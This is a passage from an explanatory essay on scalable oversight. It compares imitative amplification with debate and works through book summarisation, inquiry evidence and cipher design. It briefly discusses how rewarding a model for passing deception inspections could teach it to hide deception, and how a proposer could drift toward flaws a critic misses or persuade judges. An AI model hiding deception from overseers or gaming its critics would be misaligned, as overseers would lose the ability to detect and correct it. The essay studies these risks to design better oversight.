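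Most of the proposals also check the model's internal workings, which creates a second place for optimisation pressure. An overseer can inspect the model periodically and stop training if it finds signs of deception. Alternatively, training can reward the model for passing the inspection, which could prevent deception from developing but could also teach the model to hide it. A developer who chooses imitation to avoid pressure on the overseer may therefore reintroduce that pressure through the safety check.

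The comparison is still a good list of questions, but it contains no experiments. Training debaters has since provided some evidence about how they behave in practice, but the arguments about a full amplification tree remain largely untested.

### Why nobody has ranked imitation against debate

No experiment has trained the same model by imitative amplification and by debate. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with direct judging, and Ye and colleagues compared imitation with preference training but had no critic. The agent score difference comes close to the missing comparison because its baseline, a judge working alone, represents supervised learning. In that setup, a model is rewarded for agreeing with what the judge already believes. Debate's higher score is therefore some evidence against imitating an unaided judge. However, the benchmark didn't test an amplified overseer, who would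 consult helpers before forming a belief.

The best comparison inside a task tree does not involve debate. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models at OpenAI to summarise whole novels. A program split each book into sections. The model summarised the sections, then repeatedly summarised groups of summaries until one remained. At each level, people either wrote a summary for the model to imitate or chose the better of two that the model had written. They could work from the lower-level summaries instead of reading each whole book, which would have made labels more than 50 times as expensive.

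Reinforcement learning on people's choices clearly beat imitation and benefited more from larger models, although the model trained on preferences had usually learned from the demonstrations first and so had more training. The summaries matched human-written ones for about 5% of books, but they often left out important details. This result favours approval over imitation for ordinary quality, but it provides little evidence about judge hacking. Human preferences supplied the reward and people also rated the results, so a style that pleased raters would have counted as an improvement.

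Comparing imitation directly with debate would require a common measure of optimisation pressure, and no available measure suits both. KL divergence isn't comparable between methods. The judge's error rate on the policy's answers is the obvious measure for debate, but imitation training doesn't use the judge's verdicts. Researchers would have to collect verdicts on the imitating model's answers after training, which had not selected those answers for approval.

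Anyone comparing imitation with debate would have to decide what to hold equal, because imitation uses the overseer's time for writing answers and debate uses it for reading arguments. One reasonable design would start both methods from the same policy, give them the same weak overseer and the same total computation, and plot accuracy on held-out questions as training continues. The imitation runs should include both an overseer who writes one answer and one who picks the best of several, since Saunders showed that enough search can make imitation equivalent to seeking approval. The questions should include some that the overseer can't answer even with help, because those are the cases for which people proposed debate.

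### Summarising evidence for an inquiry

Until such a test exists, developers have to choose by looking closely at the task. Suppose a public inquiry needs an accurate summary of the evidence in hundreds of long witness statements, and nobody has time to read them all. Any trained member of staff could still summarise a few pages or combine several short summaries into one.

Imitative amplification suits this task because people can demonstrate every step. The developers would follow Wu and colleagues' book experiment and train the model on short passages before training it to combine summaries, since the higher levels depend on reasonable summaries from the lower ones. Staff would write each example without seeing the model's attempt, so a persuasive but inaccurate summary would receive no reward.

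The larger risk is that small omissions add up. If each of three levels keeps an important fact 95% of the time, the fact reaches the final summary only 86% of the time. The tree makes such losses easier to investigate, because staff can trace a claim down through the summaries to the original page. They could also have a critic search a sample of statements for missing facts and quote the passage where each one appears. Checking a quotation takes much less time than reading the statement.

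The developers should not have the overseer choose among many drafts, because repeated selection would bring back the pressure they had avoided. If the model's summaries remained clearly worse than the staff's, they might add some training on preferences, as OpenAI did. They would then need to track both the ratings and the summaries' accuracy against the original statements.

### Designing a cipher

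Suppose a company wants a model to design a new cipher, a method of encrypting messages. Its staff can recognise a successful attack by running it and checking whether it recovers the hidden message, but they don't know how to find one, so they have little to demonstrate to the model. They could ask an amplified overseer to try thousands of candidate attacks and have the model imitate whatever worked, but this would still be search, even though the model learns by imitation.

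Debate fits better. The proposer offers a cipher, the critic offers an attack, and a computer runs the attack. The critic can't win with a false objection, so there is no equivalent of the harsh critic in the pool of 100. The critic's training also puts no pressure on a human judge, because its reward depends on whether the attack works.

The weakness is that the proposer is rewarded whenever the critic fails, although a failed attack doesn't prove that a cipher is secure. Suppose 30% of the proposed ciphers have a serious flaw and the critic finds 80% of those flaws. Then 8% of the ciphers that survive are flawed. If training moves the proposer towards flaws the critic tends to miss, and the critic then finds only 20% of them, the figure rises to 26%, even if the proposer makes no more flawed ciphers than before.

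The company should therefore keep a second attacker out of training and use it only to test the survivors. It could also restrict the proposer to combinations of well-studied components, which would rule out some good designs but make it harder to hide an unfamiliar flaw. Direct judging would be a poor choice, because the model could argue persuasively that a cipher is secure far more easily than it could design a secure one.

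Few tasks have such a decisive test. If the company wanted a ten-year research plan instead, people might not know whether the plan had worked until the ten years were over, and a critic could offer arguments but not an attack that anyone could run. Debate would then depend much more on the judge's ability to resist persuasion. The company could reduce that dependence by asking for a plan whose early steps produce results it can check within months, and by having its own researchers demonstrate the parts they already know how to do.
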